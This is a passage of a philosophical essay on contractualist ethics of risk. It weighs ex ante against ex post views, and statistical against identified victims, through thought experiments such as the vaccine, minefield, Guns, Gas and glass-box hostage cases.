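His definition of "foreseeable" contains a common slip, however. He counts a harm as foreseeable if each of *n* people has a probability of roughly 1/*n* of suffering it, and treats this as the same as saying that the probability of at least one victim is close to 1. If the risks are independent, the probability of at least one victim is

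1 − (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ

which is about 0.63 for any large *n*. Steuwer gives the figures for forty million people who each face an independent risk of one in forty million. There is a 63 percent chance that at least one dies and a 26 percent chance that at least two do. The *expected* number of deaths is exactly one, but only because the chance of several deaths makes up for the 37 percent chance of none.

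The minefield example shows why it matters whether risks are independent. Each of the hundred labourers has a 1 in 100 risk, and one of them is certain to hit the field's only mine. Suppose instead that they work in a hundred separate fields, each with an independent 1 in 100 chance of containing a mine that the labourer there would hit. Each labourer's risk is the same, but the chance of at least one victim is now about 63 percent.

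For many small, independent risks, the chance of at least one victim depends only on the expected number:

| Example | Expected victims | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Stadium with $50 billion of precautions | 1 | 63% |
| Stadium with $10 million of precautions | 2 | 86% |
| Stadium with $1 million of precautions | 4 | 98% |
| People under Jeb's flight path | 10 | 99.995% |

The slip affects Fried's stadium case, if we assume that the risks to passers-by are independent, but not Jeb's, in which there is almost certain to be a victim. An ex post theorist who gives full-strength claims only to near-certain victims has to treat the cheapest stadium plan as fatal to someone, but can't treat the most expensive one that way. She then needs a rule for discounting the claim of a victim who may never exist.

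### Paying the victim

Compensation gives the ex post theorist a further reply to Ashford. Jeb's claim against air travel is so strong only because the accident leaves him much worse off. If $500,000 fully compensates him for his injury, he no longer has that objection, and the traveller's claim to fly prevails. Partial compensation can also be enough. On the numbers above, flying becomes permissible once Jeb's remaining loss falls below the traveller's 0.5. Endörfer concludes that the ex post view is much less restrictive than its critics suppose, because it can allow any risky practice whose victims receive enough compensation.

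Paying compensation does not always make it permissible to impose a risk. Endörfer imagines a rule that lets anyone load five rounds into a six-chambered gun, aim it at a stranger's legs and pull the trigger, so long as he pays in full for any injury. People could reject this rule because of how it treats them, even with full compensation. Compensation can also be so expensive that the people who have to pay it have a strong claim of their own against the practice. And no payment can make up for death, so if the debris kills Jeb, the replies in the air travel debate cannot rely on compensation.

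Endörfer objected that the ex ante view gives no reason to pay Jeb $500,000 after the accident rather than a dollar before it. The philosopher Yunmeng Cai responds that guaranteed compensation relieves people of the fear of being injured and left with nothing. Endörfer answers that people live calmly with many risks this small, and that a slightly larger payment in advance could make up for any remaining fear. Another response is to pay people both before and after the accident, with 50 cents for everyone and a further $500,000 for each victim. This package is worth a dollar in expectation, so a risk-neutral person would be just as happy with a dollar in advance and nothing afterwards, and the ex ante view still gives no reason to prefer paying victims after the accident.

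Frick's decomposition test gives an ex ante theorist a better answer. Refusing to pay Jeb is a separate act that takes place after the accident, when his loss is certain, so he has a full-strength claim to the money. If ten million travellers share the cost, each pays five cents. Although Jeb has already had his dollar, he never agreed to take it in place of later help. If he had freely made that bargain, holding him to it might be less callous.

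This answer seems to work, but it also lets the ex post theorist allow flying, which is the problem Endörfer raised for Kumar's duty of aid. The ex ante view is then less restrictive than the ex post view only where nobody can repair the harm. If debris sometimes kills farmers and a ban would kill nobody, the ex ante theorist still allows flying and the ex post theorist does not.

### Aggregation across possible worlds

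The minefield makes Frick's charge that the ex post view aggregates across possible outcomes look plausible. Each of the hundred labourers faces a risk of at most 1 percent and has a discounted claim of 0.1. A hundred such claims add up to 10, which is exactly the claim the ex post theorist gives to the victim. She therefore seems to have added up the claims of different men, each injured in a different outcome, to give one man a claim that his own risk could not support.

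The two sums match only in cases with exactly one victim. Under Vaccine 2, each of the million children has a claim of 0.008, and together these come to 8,000. But the ex post claim against Vaccine 2 is 8, which is what one child loses by dying instead of living with a paralysed leg. The ex post claim can never exceed the most that one child can lose, however many children are at risk, so the theorist who relies on it is not adding up their risks.

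Frick's account of the unlucky child's complaint also needs a small correction. The children's outcomes under Vaccine 2 are independent, so one child's survival does not cause another's death, but other children will almost certainly die whatever happens to her. Frick instead bases her complaint on the thought that if she had been lucky, someone else would have died. This is true in the minefield, where one labourer's escape means another's injury.

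Rüger defends the ex post view by asking what is wrong with aggregation. He quotes C. S. Lewis, who imagined two people in a room, each with a toothache. We can say that the room contains twice the pain of one toothache, but nobody feels that doubled pain. Adding up headaches is suspect for the same reason. The injury in the minefield is different, because one labourer will suffer all of it. Rüger contrasts this with a version of Miners in which the money for Jones's rescue could instead buy aspirin for the other miners' headaches. However many other miners there are, none would suffer a harm as large as Jones's death.

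The number of people still matters on this view. If ten people each face a one in a million risk of death, almost certainly none of them will die, and the ex post theorist may allow the risk. If ten million people face the same risk, almost certainly someone will die, and she may have to forbid it, even though each person's risk is the same. Rüger accepts that this is a kind of aggregation, but sees no reason to object to it unless someone gives a separate argument. I think he is right that it differs from adding up headaches, because the larger number makes it more likely that someone will suffer a serious loss without making that loss any bigger.

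If an ex post theorist denies that certainty strengthens anyone's claim, as she can in Clara's case, then giving the children Vaccine 2 is wrong simply because some of them die who would otherwise have lived. The ministry's near-certainty that this would happen explains only why it should have *decided* against the vaccine. Ann, treated alone, has just as strong a claim if she dies. An unwelcome result is that her guardian then acted wrongly in giving her Vaccine 2, even though it was the sensible decision. People do sometimes talk this way, for instance about a doctor who prescribes the best available drug to a patient with an undetectable allergy. But a ministry that has not yet chosen needs to know what to decide, so the theorist must still say how a decision should depend on the chance that someone will die.

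Steuwer raises a different doubt about the victim's claim. He imagines a president who has approved a dangerous measure and tries to justify it to the person it will kill, "whoever he or she turns out to be". If a random process has yet to pick that person, he argues, the president is not addressing anyone in particular, but contractualism is supposed to require justification to each person separately. An ex post theorist can reply that there will soon be a particular victim, who will have lost her whole life, and that the president ought to be able to give her the same justification then.

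## Discounting when perhaps nobody will be harmed

The ex post view still lacks a rule for cases like the most expensive version of Fried's stadium, which may well kill nobody.

### Dust, Wheel and Guns

Otsuka (2015), in *Risking life and limb*, approaches the problem through a sequence of cases, which Steuwer retells and extends. A comet is carrying a pathogen that will kill millions of people, and the government can stop it in two ways. One releases a hazard over Florida, where a man called Bob Johnson will certainly lose a leg. The other has a side effect on the forty million people of California, and only this side effect changes from case to case:

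- **Dust:** a dust cloud will kill exactly one Californian, who has a rare genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who has it.
- **Wheel:** a giant roulette wheel in the sky will drop a ball that kills exactly one Californian. The wheel is truly random, so nothing settles in advance who it will be.
- **Guns:** a gun points at each Californian. Each gun has a one in forty million chance of firing and killing its target, independently of the others.

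Each Californian faces the same risk in all three cases. On the scale used for the vaccines, where death counts as a loss of 10 points, her discounted claim is 10 ÷ 40,000,000, or 0.00000025. Suppose losing his leg counts as a loss of 2 points for Bob. If we discount each Californian's claim by her own risk, Bob's claim is far stronger in every case, and the government should choose California.

Otsuka thinks it should choose Florida in both Dust and Wheel. Someone will lose her life, and he argues that our ignorance of who she is does not weaken the case for saving her. He thinks it makes hardly any difference if, as in Wheel, there is not yet any fact about who she is. (Steuwer's own view separates the two cases.)

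Guns is harder, because the number of victims is also uncertain. The chances of at least one, two and three deaths are 63, 26 and 8 percent. An ex post theorist could follow Reibetanz and give full-strength claims only where harm is certain, which would leave Guns to the ex ante method.

Steuwer objects that this makes too much depend on tiny possibilities. Imagine a coin toss that benefits one person and harms another, with the result deciding who is harmed. Someone is certain to suffer, so the theorist may have to forbid the toss even if it is a good bet for both people. But a coin can land on its edge. If nobody suffers when it does, harm is no longer certain and the toss becomes permissible, even though nothing morally important has changed.

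Requiring near-certainty instead of certainty only moves the point at which claims suddenly become stronger. Suppose a victim gets a full-strength claim once the chance that someone will be harmed reaches 99 percent. With individual risks of one in forty million, that happens when about 184 million people are at risk. At that number, the strongest claim jumps from 0.00000025 to 10. A sensible rule should let the claim grow gradually as the chance of harm rises.

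### Ranking the victims

Otsuka proposes that we discount a claim against a harm by the chance that *someone* will suffer it, not by any particular person's chance. In Dust and Wheel that chance is 100 percent, so the claim against choosing California is 10. In Guns it is 63 percent, so the claim is 6.3, which still outweighs Bob's 2.

Otsuka also holds that when we know neither who the victims will be nor how many, we still have the same reason to prevent the greatest expected harm. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) quotes him as saying that what matters in his cases is "simply the expected number" of people who would suffer. This is a different measure, by which the claim against Guns should be 10, because the expected number of deaths is one, as in Wheel. Otsuka does not have to choose between the measures in his cases, since 6.3 and 10 both exceed 2. But if Bob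 stood to lose 8 points, the two measures would give opposite answers.

Steuwer offers a more precise version of the first idea, although he rejects the ex post view. For each possible outcome, we list all Californians from worst off to best off, using some further criterion to break ties. "The worst-off Californian" is whoever comes first on the list, so the phrase refers to different people in different outcomes. We then discount the claim attached to each place on the list by the chance that the person in that place will suffer the harm. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, describes the same method but discounts by the difference an intervention makes to that chance.

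In Guns, the worst-off Californian has a claim of 6.3, the second worst-off 2.6, the third 0.8 and the fourth 0.2. The remaining claims are smaller, and all the claims together come to 10. They do so because the expected number of deaths always equals the chance of at least one death, plus the chance of at least two, plus the chance of at least three, and so on. Otsuka's "chance that someone" dies is the first term of this sum, and his "expected number" is the whole sum.

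Francis sharpens Frick's charge of aggregation by asking who holds the claim of 6.3. Francis uses a lottery, but the argument applies equally to Guns. Suppose a gun points at only one Californian, Bill. His claim must be very weak, since we may run risks of that size to drive someone with a broken finger to hospital. If Bill has a strong claim when guns also point at everyone else, its strength depends on how many other people are at risk, but non-aggregationists are supposed to assess each person's claim on its own. If his claim is still weak, so is everyone else's, and nobody holds the claim of 6.3.

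An ex post theorist can answer Francis as she answers Frick, by saying that the number of people at risk affects only the chance that somebody will have a claim of 10, and that 6.3 is the weight a chooser should give to this chance. But the ranked claims are then tools for making decisions, not objections that any actual person could raise. Steuwer recommended ranking to ex post theorists because it seemed to give them objections that actual people could raise.

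### Is certain harm special?

Ranking leaves open whether Guns is easier to justify than Wheel. The strongest claim is weaker in Guns, but the second and third worst-off have claims only in Guns. Steuwer thinks an ex post theorist should treat the two cases alike. He bases this on a principle he calls Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss, under which we should treat two cases the same way if they have the same expected loss and differ only in how the possible losses are spread over the possible outcomes.

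Steuwer reports that the philosopher Victor Tadros disagrees. Suppose one option is certain to kill exactly one person, while another has a 25 percent chance of killing nobody, a 50 percent chance of killing one person and a 25 percent chance of killing two. The expected number of deaths is one under both options, and each person's risk is the same. Tadros would choose the second option, because he thinks we have a special reason to avoid harm that is certain to happen. He adds that two deaths are not twice as hard to justify as one, because no single person suffers both.

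Steuwer replies that a death is just as bad for the person who dies no matter how many others die with her. If the second victim's death counts for less than the first's, her loss gets less weight merely because somebody else died too.

This is a strong reply, but it does not quite establish equal treatment. The ranked claims against Tadros's first option are 10 and 0, and those against his second are 7.5 and 2.5. The totals are equal, but a theorist who compares only the strongest claims will side with Tadros. To treat the options as equal, she has to add the second victim's claim to the first's. Theorists who would save five swimmers rather than one already count further deaths, at least when the strongest claims are tied, so they will find it hard to ignore the second victim here. Another weakness of Tadros's position is that nobody at risk has a personal reason to prefer the second option,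 since each person's risk is the same under both.

### Gas

Steuwer then adds a case that sets ranking against equal treatment. In Gas, the side effect is a gas that will drift over California. There is a one in forty million chance, again truly random, that the gas will become toxic. If it does, it will kill every Californian. Otherwise it will harm nobody.

| Case | Expected deaths | Chance of at least one death | Claim of any particular Californian | Strongest ranked claim |
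|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | 1 | 100% | 0.00000025 | 10 |
| Wheel | 1 | 100% | 0.00000025 | 10 |
| Guns | 1 | 63% | 0.00000025 | 6.3 |
| Gas | 1 | 1 in 40 million | 0.00000025 | 0.00000025 |

The conflict arises as follows:

1. The ex post theorist wants to spare the Californians in Wheel and Guns, even though Bob will lose his leg.
2. The expected number of deaths in Gas is also one, so by equal treatment she should spare them there too.
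3. In Gas, all Californians share the same fate. The worst-off Californian therefore has the same one in forty million chance of dying as the best-off, and every ranked claim is 0.00000025.
4. Bob's claim of 2 is far stronger than any of these, so by ranking she should release the gas.
5. She could avoid this result by adding up the forty million tiny claims, which come to 10. But millions of football fans also have tiny claims to see a World Cup match, and she refuses to let those add up to more than the pain of the technician in Scanlon's transmitter room.

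Releasing the gas may not seem outrageous when the risk is so small, but the same reasoning has worse results at higher probabilities. If the gas had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone in California, the expected number of deaths would be four million. Every ranked claim would still be 1, so a theorist who compared claims strictly one to one would release the gas to save Bob's leg. A strict ex ante theorist would do the same, because each Californian's own claim would also be 1. To avoid this, either theorist must let claims of 1 add up against a claim of 2, as limited aggregation would probably allow. That does not help with the original Gas, where the claims against releasing the gas are millions of times weaker than Bob's.

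Steuwer considers two repairs. The first, based on a suggestion of Scanlon's, multiplies each claim by the number of people who have an equally strong one. This gives the right total in Gas, but it also gives the football fans a combined claim that can outweigh the technician's.

The other repair is to treat even a tiny risk of death as relevant to the loss of a leg, because death is at stake, while treating the fans' annoyance as irrelevant to the technician's pain. Steuwer has three objections:

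- An ex ante theorist can say the same thing. She can then add up the Californians' tiny claims in Wheel and choose Florida, so she no longer needs the ex post view to get that answer. Francis, who defends a modified ex ante view, does count small risks of death as relevant to certain death.
- The repair still treats expected deaths and certain deaths differently. Suppose one fan's claim to fifteen minutes of football is as strong as one person's claim against a one in forty million risk of death. It would be absurd to spare one person this risk rather than let a million fans see the match, so the fans' claims must be able to add up against risks of death. Enough fans could then outweigh forty million such risks, which amount to one expected death. But no number of fans can outweigh the life of one identified person.
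- The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that if we can save either of two people, we should not choose between them on the ground that saving one would also cure a third person's sore throat. But if tiny risks of death are always relevant, we would *have* to save whichever person does not need an ambulance, since ambulances slightly endanger other people.

The third objection is the least convincing. When two rescues are otherwise equal, it does not seem disrespectful to choose the one that endangers fewer bystanders. The second objection is much harder to answer, and Steuwer concludes that the ex post theorist should release the gas and give up equal treatment. In that case her view, like Frick's, sometimes gives statistical lives less protection than identified ones, and the two views differ in this respect only in degree.

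### How many miners will die?

The number of victims is also uncertain in Frick's Miners. Rüger points out that the safety work has about a 60 percent chance of saving two or more lives, which would be enough to outweigh Jones's claim.

Rüger is right that two expected deaths are not the same as two certain ones. But 60 percent is more likely than not, and Rüger does not establish how high the chance must be before we should abandon Jones. Rüger's argument also conflicts with Otsuka's advice to prevent the greatest expected harm, which favours the safety work.

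Ranking gives a more definite answer. If the safety work has an independent 2 percent chance of saving each of the hundred other miners, their three strongest ranked claims are 8.7, 6.0 and 3.2, while Jones's is 10. On Curran's version, their strongest claim is 5.4, because the chance that at least two miners die falls from 81 to 26 percent. On both versions, a theorist who compares claims one to one should rescue Jones.

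With 1,000 other miners, the strongest ranked claim is 9.99999998, and a strict theorist would still rescue Jones, as on Frick's view. But the ten strongest ranked claims are all above 9.9. If the theorist treats such close claims as tied and lets numbers break the tie, she will choose the safety work. This gives ranking an advantage over Frick's view in this case, because Frick appeals to principles outside contractualism and she does not.

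### Does it matter who decides?

Another of Steuwer's cases raises the objection that the strongest ranked claim grows with the number of people at risk. A pollutant in California's groundwater will cause every resident to lose a little finger. A chemical can neutralise it, but gives each person an independent one-in-forty-million risk of death. If the state government decides for everyone, the chance that somebody dies is 63 percent and the strongest ranked claim is 6.3. If losing a finger counts for half a point, ranking forbids using the chemical.

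Now suppose that each county decides for itself. Santa Barbara County has about 450,000 residents, so the chance that anyone there dies is just over 1 percent and the strongest ranked claim is about 0.11. Ranking therefore allows the county, and every other county of that size or smaller, to use the chemical. Yet if all of them do, each Californian faces exactly the risk she would have faced under the state's decision. Steuwer asks whom the state would be wronging, given that no county would be wronging anyone.

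An ex post theorist might reply that contractualists assess general principles, not single decisions. A principle that lets every county use the chemical carries the same 63 percent chance of a death as the state's decision, so she can forbid both. But a principle that lets everyone drive to the shops is certain to result in deaths. If she assesses principles by their total effects, she can no longer use the fact that a single trip will almost certainly kill nobody to answer Ashford's objection that her view would forbid ordinary life.

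### Gun and Box

*Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (Zameska 2025) argues against equal treatment from within the ex post view. Suppose you must do one of two things. In Gun, you point a six-chamber revolver at someone and pull the trigger once, after one chamber has been loaded and the cylinder spun. In Box, you press a button that destroys a closed box, and there is a one in six chance that someone is inside. Either act has a one in six chance of killing one person, so equal treatment gives you no reason to prefer one to the other.

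Zameska argues that you should destroy the box. In contractualism we owe justification to actual people, and the standpoints from which we imagine their objections are only a way of representing people we cannot identify. The person facing the revolver certainly exists, but the standpoint of the person in the box may represent nobody. If someone is in the box, you can justify either choice, because the claims on each side are equally strong. If the box is empty and you shoot, you have endangered a real person for nobody's sake. Destroying the box is therefore sometimes easier to justify and, Zameska thinks, never harder.

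Zameska argues that a general rule of tossing a coin would be worse, even if it led to the same number of deaths in the long run, because it would sometimes tell people to shoot when the box is empty. Zameska puts this at about one case in six, but it would happen in five cases out of twelve, since the coin selects the revolver half the time and the box is empty five times out of six.

The argument has a serious flaw. Zameska notes that the contents of the box and the position of the bullet are both already settled when you choose, but considers only what would follow if the box were full or empty, not what would follow if the chamber were loaded or empty. There are 5 chances in 36 that the box is empty and the chamber is loaded, in which case shooting kills someone without protecting anyone. It is equally likely that the box is full and the chamber is empty, in which case destroying the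 box kills someone to protect a person who was never going to be shot.

Zameska could reply that the person facing the revolver has a claim against being put at risk, even if the chamber is empty. But that claim is against a one in six risk of death, while anyone in the box faces certain death. Zameska's result that destroying the box is never harder to justify depends on giving the person facing the revolver a full-strength claim.

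Zameska also sketches a rule that discounts claims by the chance that the person exists, but not by the chance that she will be harmed. The person facing the revolver would keep a claim of 10, and the person who may be in the box would have a claim of 1.67. If the revolver had a million chambers and the box had an even chance of containing someone, the claims would be 10 and 5, and you would still have to destroy the box. Zameska accepts that the view also seems to favour destroying the box when there is a one in six chance that it holds a hundred people, but attributes this to contractualism's general refusal to aggregate.

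Zameska hopes to give a limited defence of the priority people give to identified victims over statistical ones. But the argument concerns people who may not exist, whereas everyone at risk in Guns and Miners certainly exists, and the uncertainty is about who will die. Zameska is right that we owe nothing to an empty box. But when we do not know whether the box is empty, it is natural to discount for that uncertainty as we discount for the position of the bullet. Both claims are then 1.67, and there is nothing wrong with tossing a coin. An ex post theorist who gives up equal treatment therefore has to do so because of Gas, not Gun and Box.

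## Deciding whose risk counts when the victims are unknown

A person's chance of suffering a harm can depend on how we describe her. Suppose Vaccine 3 will fail to save 1,000 children who share a trait, but the ministry does not know who they are. Given what the ministry knows, Ann has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. "The youngest child with the trait" is certain to die, and she may be Ann. An ex ante theorist has to decide which of these two probabilities to use.

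### The lost list

Rüger bases his main objection to Frick on a case like this, which he calls Vaccine 3*. Doctors have tested all one million children and found exactly 1,000 for whom the vaccine will do nothing, but a computer failure makes them lose the names before they can tell anyone the results.

As far as the ministry can tell, Vaccine 3* gives each child the same odds as Vaccine 2, so each child's expected utility is 9.99, compared with 8 under Vaccine 1. On Frick's view, the ministry should therefore choose Vaccine 3* over Vaccine 1, but Vaccine 1 over Vaccine 3. Yet Vaccines 3 and 3* could be the same drug, and the same children could die in both cases.

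Rüger thinks the missing names can't matter this much. He imagines two such vaccines, 3* and 3**, each of which will fail a different unknown group of 1,000. The ministry has no reason to prefer either, so it picks Vaccine 3* at random. Then someone recovers the names of the children it will fail. Rüger argues that the ministry should not switch, because switching would be an unnecessary "second lottery" that favoured the children doomed under one vaccine over those doomed under the other. Frick's view seems to require the switch, because a child on the recovered list has an expected utility of 0 under Vaccine 3* and 9.99 under Vaccine 3**, while any other child would lose only 0.01 by switching. If there were always another vaccine whose list was still missing, the ministry would have to switch every time it recovered a list, without expecting to save any more lives.

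This example does not settle the matter, because the ministry has already drawn lots and fairness may require it to accept the result. No lots are drawn before the choice between Vaccines 3 and 3*, so someone might prefer Vaccine 3* because it works like a lottery among all the children, whereas choosing Vaccine 3 abandons 1,000 named ones. That reason can decide between two options under which equally many children die, but it does not justify choosing Vaccine 3* over Vaccine 1, which would save everyone.

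### Hostages in glass boxes

Rüger's other case makes the sacrifice more vivid. A villain has locked 26 hostages, from Ann to Zeta, in separate glass boxes. One box is made of ordinary glass and the other 25 of extra-heavy glass. You must choose between two options, and if you refuse, he will kill everyone:

- He fires one shot at the ordinary box, which kills the person inside and leaves the others unharmed.
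- He fires at each of the 25 heavy boxes. The glass stops the bullets, but flying debris permanently disfigures the people inside, leaving them at 9.5 on the 10-point scale.

If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, both views imply that you should spare her, because her claim is 10 and nobody else's is more than 0.5.

Now suppose that the boxes are opaque, and neither you nor the hostages know who is in the ordinary one. Each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being there, so her expected utility is:

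- if the villain shoots at the ordinary box: (25/26 × 10) + (1/26 × 0) = 9.62
- if he shoots at the heavy boxes: (1/26 × 10) + (25/26 × 9.5) = 9.52

Every hostage has better prospects if you let the villain kill whoever is in the ordinary box. A guardian who cared only about Ann would ask you to do this, as would a guardian for any other hostage. So on Frick's view you should spare Zeta if you can see her but let her die if you can't.

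Frick's distinction between knowing that someone will die and there being a particular person who we know will die does not help him here, because someone is already in the ordinary box and you know that she will die if you choose that shot. He also cannot appeal to principles outside contractualism, as he does when the number of miners grows, because the principle he suggests concerns people's well-being in general and also favours the shot that kills her. The 25 losses of 0.5 total 12.5, which is more than the 10 lost in one death.

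### Why the largest total wins

The result does not depend on Rüger's numbers. Suppose an option will put *n* people in *n* positions, with utilities *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on up to *u*ₙ. If each person is equally likely to end up in each position, everyone's expected utility is

(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ) ÷ *n*

which is the group's average. Since *n* is the same for every option, the option with the highest average also has the largest total. The ex ante view therefore always agrees with utilitarianism in these cases. Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism works in the same way, but here nobody has to imagine an equal chance of being anyone, because the chooser really does not know who is in which position.

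With *n* hostages, the total is 10(*n* − 1) if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 10 + 9.5(*n* − 1) if he shoots at the others. The first total is larger when 0.5(*n* − 1) is more than 10, so the options tie at 21 hostages, and with 22 or more the ex ante view favours killing the person in the ordinary box. If you can see who she is, the view never favours killing her, however many hostages there are.

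The same holds for headaches. Suppose one unknown member of a group will die unless we help her, and helping her will give everyone else a headache. If a death is as bad as ten million headaches, the ex ante view lets her die once the others number more than ten million. A utilitarian would let Ann die at the same number in Death versus Headaches.

Frick calls this "counting the numbers without aggregating", which is fair in one way, because nobody adds one hostage's disfigurement to another's. Each hostage adds up only her own possible futures, and a larger group makes it less likely, on the evidence, that she is the one in the ordinary box. Rüger replies that the number of hostages does not change what any of them stands to suffer. One hostage is already in the ordinary box, so the disagreement is about whether a 1 in 26 risk is a fact about each hostage or only about what people know.

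In *Should We Wish Well to All?*, Caspar Hare (2016) defends doing what is expectedly best for everybody, even when egalitarians and others object. He argues, much as Frick does, that we may act in one person's expected interests when we deal with her alone, and that many such dealings can make up our dealings with a group. This argument fits the vaccines better than the boxes. A nurse who gives Vaccine 3* treats one child at a time, and each injection is a good bet for that child. But a single shot affects all 26 hostages, so nobody can accept the gamble for Ann alone. Someone could still defend the shot as the choice all the hostages would make behind a veil of ignorance. A review of Hare's earlier book, *The Limits of Kindness*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes a resemblance between his approach to choices under ignorance and utilitarians' use of that veil.

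Another diagnosis is that the ex ante calculation hides a conflict of interest. Ossenkopp (2026), in *Intertwined Fates and Why Ex-Ante Contractualism Cannot Handle Them*, discusses a vaccine that kills the ten people in a town who have a certain gene and saves everyone else from losing a finger. Nobody knows who the ten are. If a finger is worth half a point, the ex ante view favours vaccinating any town of more than 200 people. Ossenkopp argues that the ten have interests opposed to everyone else's, unlike people who face separate risks. He proposes a version of the ex ante view that accounts for how one person's outcome depends on another's.

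He is right about the conflict, but dependence between the children's risks may not be the best way to detect it. If Ann turns out to be one of the 1,000 children doomed under Vaccine 3*, Bob's risk falls only from 0.001 to about 0.000999. If each child had instead inherited the trait by a separate 1 in 1,000 chance, Ann's result would not change Bob's risk. About 1,000 children would still be doomed, and their interests would conflict with the others' just as much.

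### One person under two names

Anna Mahtani, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* that "each person's expected utility" is not yet well defined. The German philosopher Gottlob Frege observed that the Greeks called Venus "Hesperus" when they saw it in the evening and "Phosphorus" when they saw it in the morning. Someone who did not know that these were the same object could reasonably believe things about Hesperus that she did not believe about Phosphorus. In the same way, she could have different beliefs about one person under two names if she did not know that both referred to that person.

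In Mahtani's example, a doctor called Penelope has one dose of medicine and two patients, Alice and Belinda. Reception tells her that a Ms Smith has arrived and that a Ms Jones will be late. Penelope does not know whether Ms Smith is Alice or Belinda, and thinks both equally likely. A full dose is worth 10 to a patient, half a dose 4 and no dose 0. She can give the whole dose to Ms Smith or split it between the two patients.

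| Patient | Expected utility if the first to arrive gets the dose | Expected utility if Penelope splits it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 4 |
| Belinda | 5 | 4 |
| Ms Smith | 10 | 4 |
| Ms Jones | 0 | 4 |

The table includes only two patients. Giving the dose to the first arrival is better for both if Penelope thinks of them by first name, but much worse for one of them if she thinks of them by surname. Ex ante Pareto requires her to give away the whole dose in the first case and does not settle what she should do in the second.

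One might try to find the right set of names. Mahtani argues that no set has a special status:

- Insisting on proper names doesn't help, because people can invent them. If a coin has rolled under the sofa, we can use "Frank" for Chris if it landed heads and for Dom if it landed tails.
- Nor can we require names that pick out the same person in every situation the chooser thinks possible. Someone may wonder whether George Orwell was Eric Blair, so those two ordinary names cannot both meet the requirement.
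- If we used the names about which the chooser had the most information, learning a trivial fact about someone could change what she ought to do.

Two readings of ex ante Pareto remain. On one, an option is preferable if it is better for everyone under *at least one* set of names. This turns the principle into utilitarianism, because in almost any real case we can invent names under which everyone has an equal expected share of the total. Suppose six people will get 6, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and someone has rolled a die out of sight. If the name "G" refers to whichever of the six the die has picked, G's expected utility is 2, the average. We can define five more names by shifting along one person at a time, and each has the same expected utility. Under these names, an option with a larger total is better for everyone.

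Mahtani prefers the other reading, on which the option must be better for everyone under *every* set of names. The principle then no longer implies that you should kill the hostage, since "the person in the ordinary box" has an expected utility of 0 if you do. But this test is harder to pass, so the principle applies in fewer cases, and it no longer supports Vaccine 2 either. We can use "Clara" to name the youngest child whom Vaccine 2 will fail to protect, and Clara would be far better off with Vaccine 1. To keep this as his strongest example, Frick would have to explain why the invented name does not count.

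### Counting only objective risk

Steuwer offers such an explanation with a view he calls *objective ex ante contractualism*. On this view, a person's claim depends on her objective probability of harm, and we count only the claims of people whose identity is already settled when we choose, even if no one knows who they are. The youngest child with the fatal trait is a particular child now, and her risk is 100 percent. If Vaccine 2 fails at random after the injection, there is not yet a particular child it will fail, so "Clara" does not refer to anyone who could object.

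Steuwer argues for this by comparing two other speeches with the president's speech to a victim whom chance has yet to pick. In one, the president addresses Charlotte Williams of Santa Barbara, born on 1 June 1975, and in the other, "the Californian with the genetic predisposition". On Frick's view, the important difference is between having a name and not having one. Steuwer replies that what matters for contractualists is whether we *could* justify an act to each person, not whether we can find her and do so. They already count objections that nobody will ever raise, so they should not ignore an objection because we can't locate the person who has it. Charlotte Williams's name and date of birth add nothing morally important to the description "the Californian with the genetic predisposition". Suikkanen similarly objects that ex ante views give moral importance to irrelevant information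 about people's identity.

Steuwer's doctoral thesis, *One-by-One* (2020), adds that Mahtani's problem arises only for epistemic probability. If Alice has already arrived first, she is objectively certain to get the dose under Penelope's first policy, whether Penelope thinks of her as Alice or as Ms Smith.

The view also limits Frick's argument from the single-person case. If Vaccine 2 fails purely at random, every child could know everything about herself and still want it. But 1,000 children would refuse Vaccine 3* if they knew the facts. Steuwer sees no reason to respect the hypothetical consent of someone who would agree only because she lacked information.

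The three views give these verdicts:

| Choice | Epistemic ex ante (Frick) | Objective ex ante (Steuwer) | Ex post (Rüger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 or 2, if Vaccine 2 fails at random | Vaccine 2 | Vaccine 2 | Vaccine 1 |
| Vaccine 1 or 2, if Vaccine 2 fails because of a hidden trait | Vaccine 2 | Vaccine 1 | Vaccine 1 |
| Vaccine 1 or 3 | Vaccine 1 | Vaccine 1 | Vaccine 1 |
| Vaccine 1 or 3* | Vaccine 3* | Vaccine 1 | Vaccine 1 |

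Steuwer uses an idea of Broome's about lotteries to defend the claim that the right choice depends on how a vaccine fails. Someone who loses a fair draw has a complaint, but she would have a bigger one if she had never had a chance of winning. Likewise, a doomed child has a bigger complaint than an unlucky one, because we can't tell the doomed child that she could easily have lived.

Steuwer also uses a story from the Second World War, although its source, Anatol Rapoport, could not vouch for it. Pilots at an Allied base in the Pacific had a 1 in 4 chance of surviving their missions. Under a proposed plan, half of them, chosen by lot, would fly one way with more bombs and too little fuel to return, while the other half stayed home. This would have raised everyone's chance of survival to 1 in 2, but the base rejected it. In Steuwer's variation, every pilot takes off without knowing whether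 his plane is one of the doomed ones. Epistemic ex ante theorists should approve because each pilot's risk of death falls from 75 to 50 percent, and ex post theorists should approve because fewer pilots die. Steuwer thinks the plan is still wrong, and of these three views, only his implies that it is.

The example also raises a difficulty for him, though. Every pilot, asked before take-off, would have good reason to prefer the plan, and if the commanders reject it, 25 more men in every hundred die. Nir Eyal, another philosopher, has suggested that the plan repels us because the commanders take part in killing their own men. Steuwer answers that he would feel the same if sabotage had emptied the fuel tanks and the commanders had only to decide whether to call the planes back. Many readers may find that their reaction changes in that case.

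### Do we ever face objective risks?

Rüger and Frick reject Steuwer's distinction. If the laws of physics settle everything in advance, nobody is ever luckless in Steuwer's sense, and Vaccine 2 is a case of hidden doom. Rüger thinks a moral theory should not depend on whether objective chances exist.

Steuwer replies that an event can be settled at the level of particles and still be chancy at the level of people and objects. Perhaps a coin will land heads if someone flips it with a force between 0.18345 and 0.18348 newtons, and tails if the force is very slightly greater. People can choose to flip the coin but not to flip it that precisely, and no description of the world in ordinary terms settles how it will land. He adds that scientists use probabilistic laws to explain why ice melts, and that our ignorance could not explain this.

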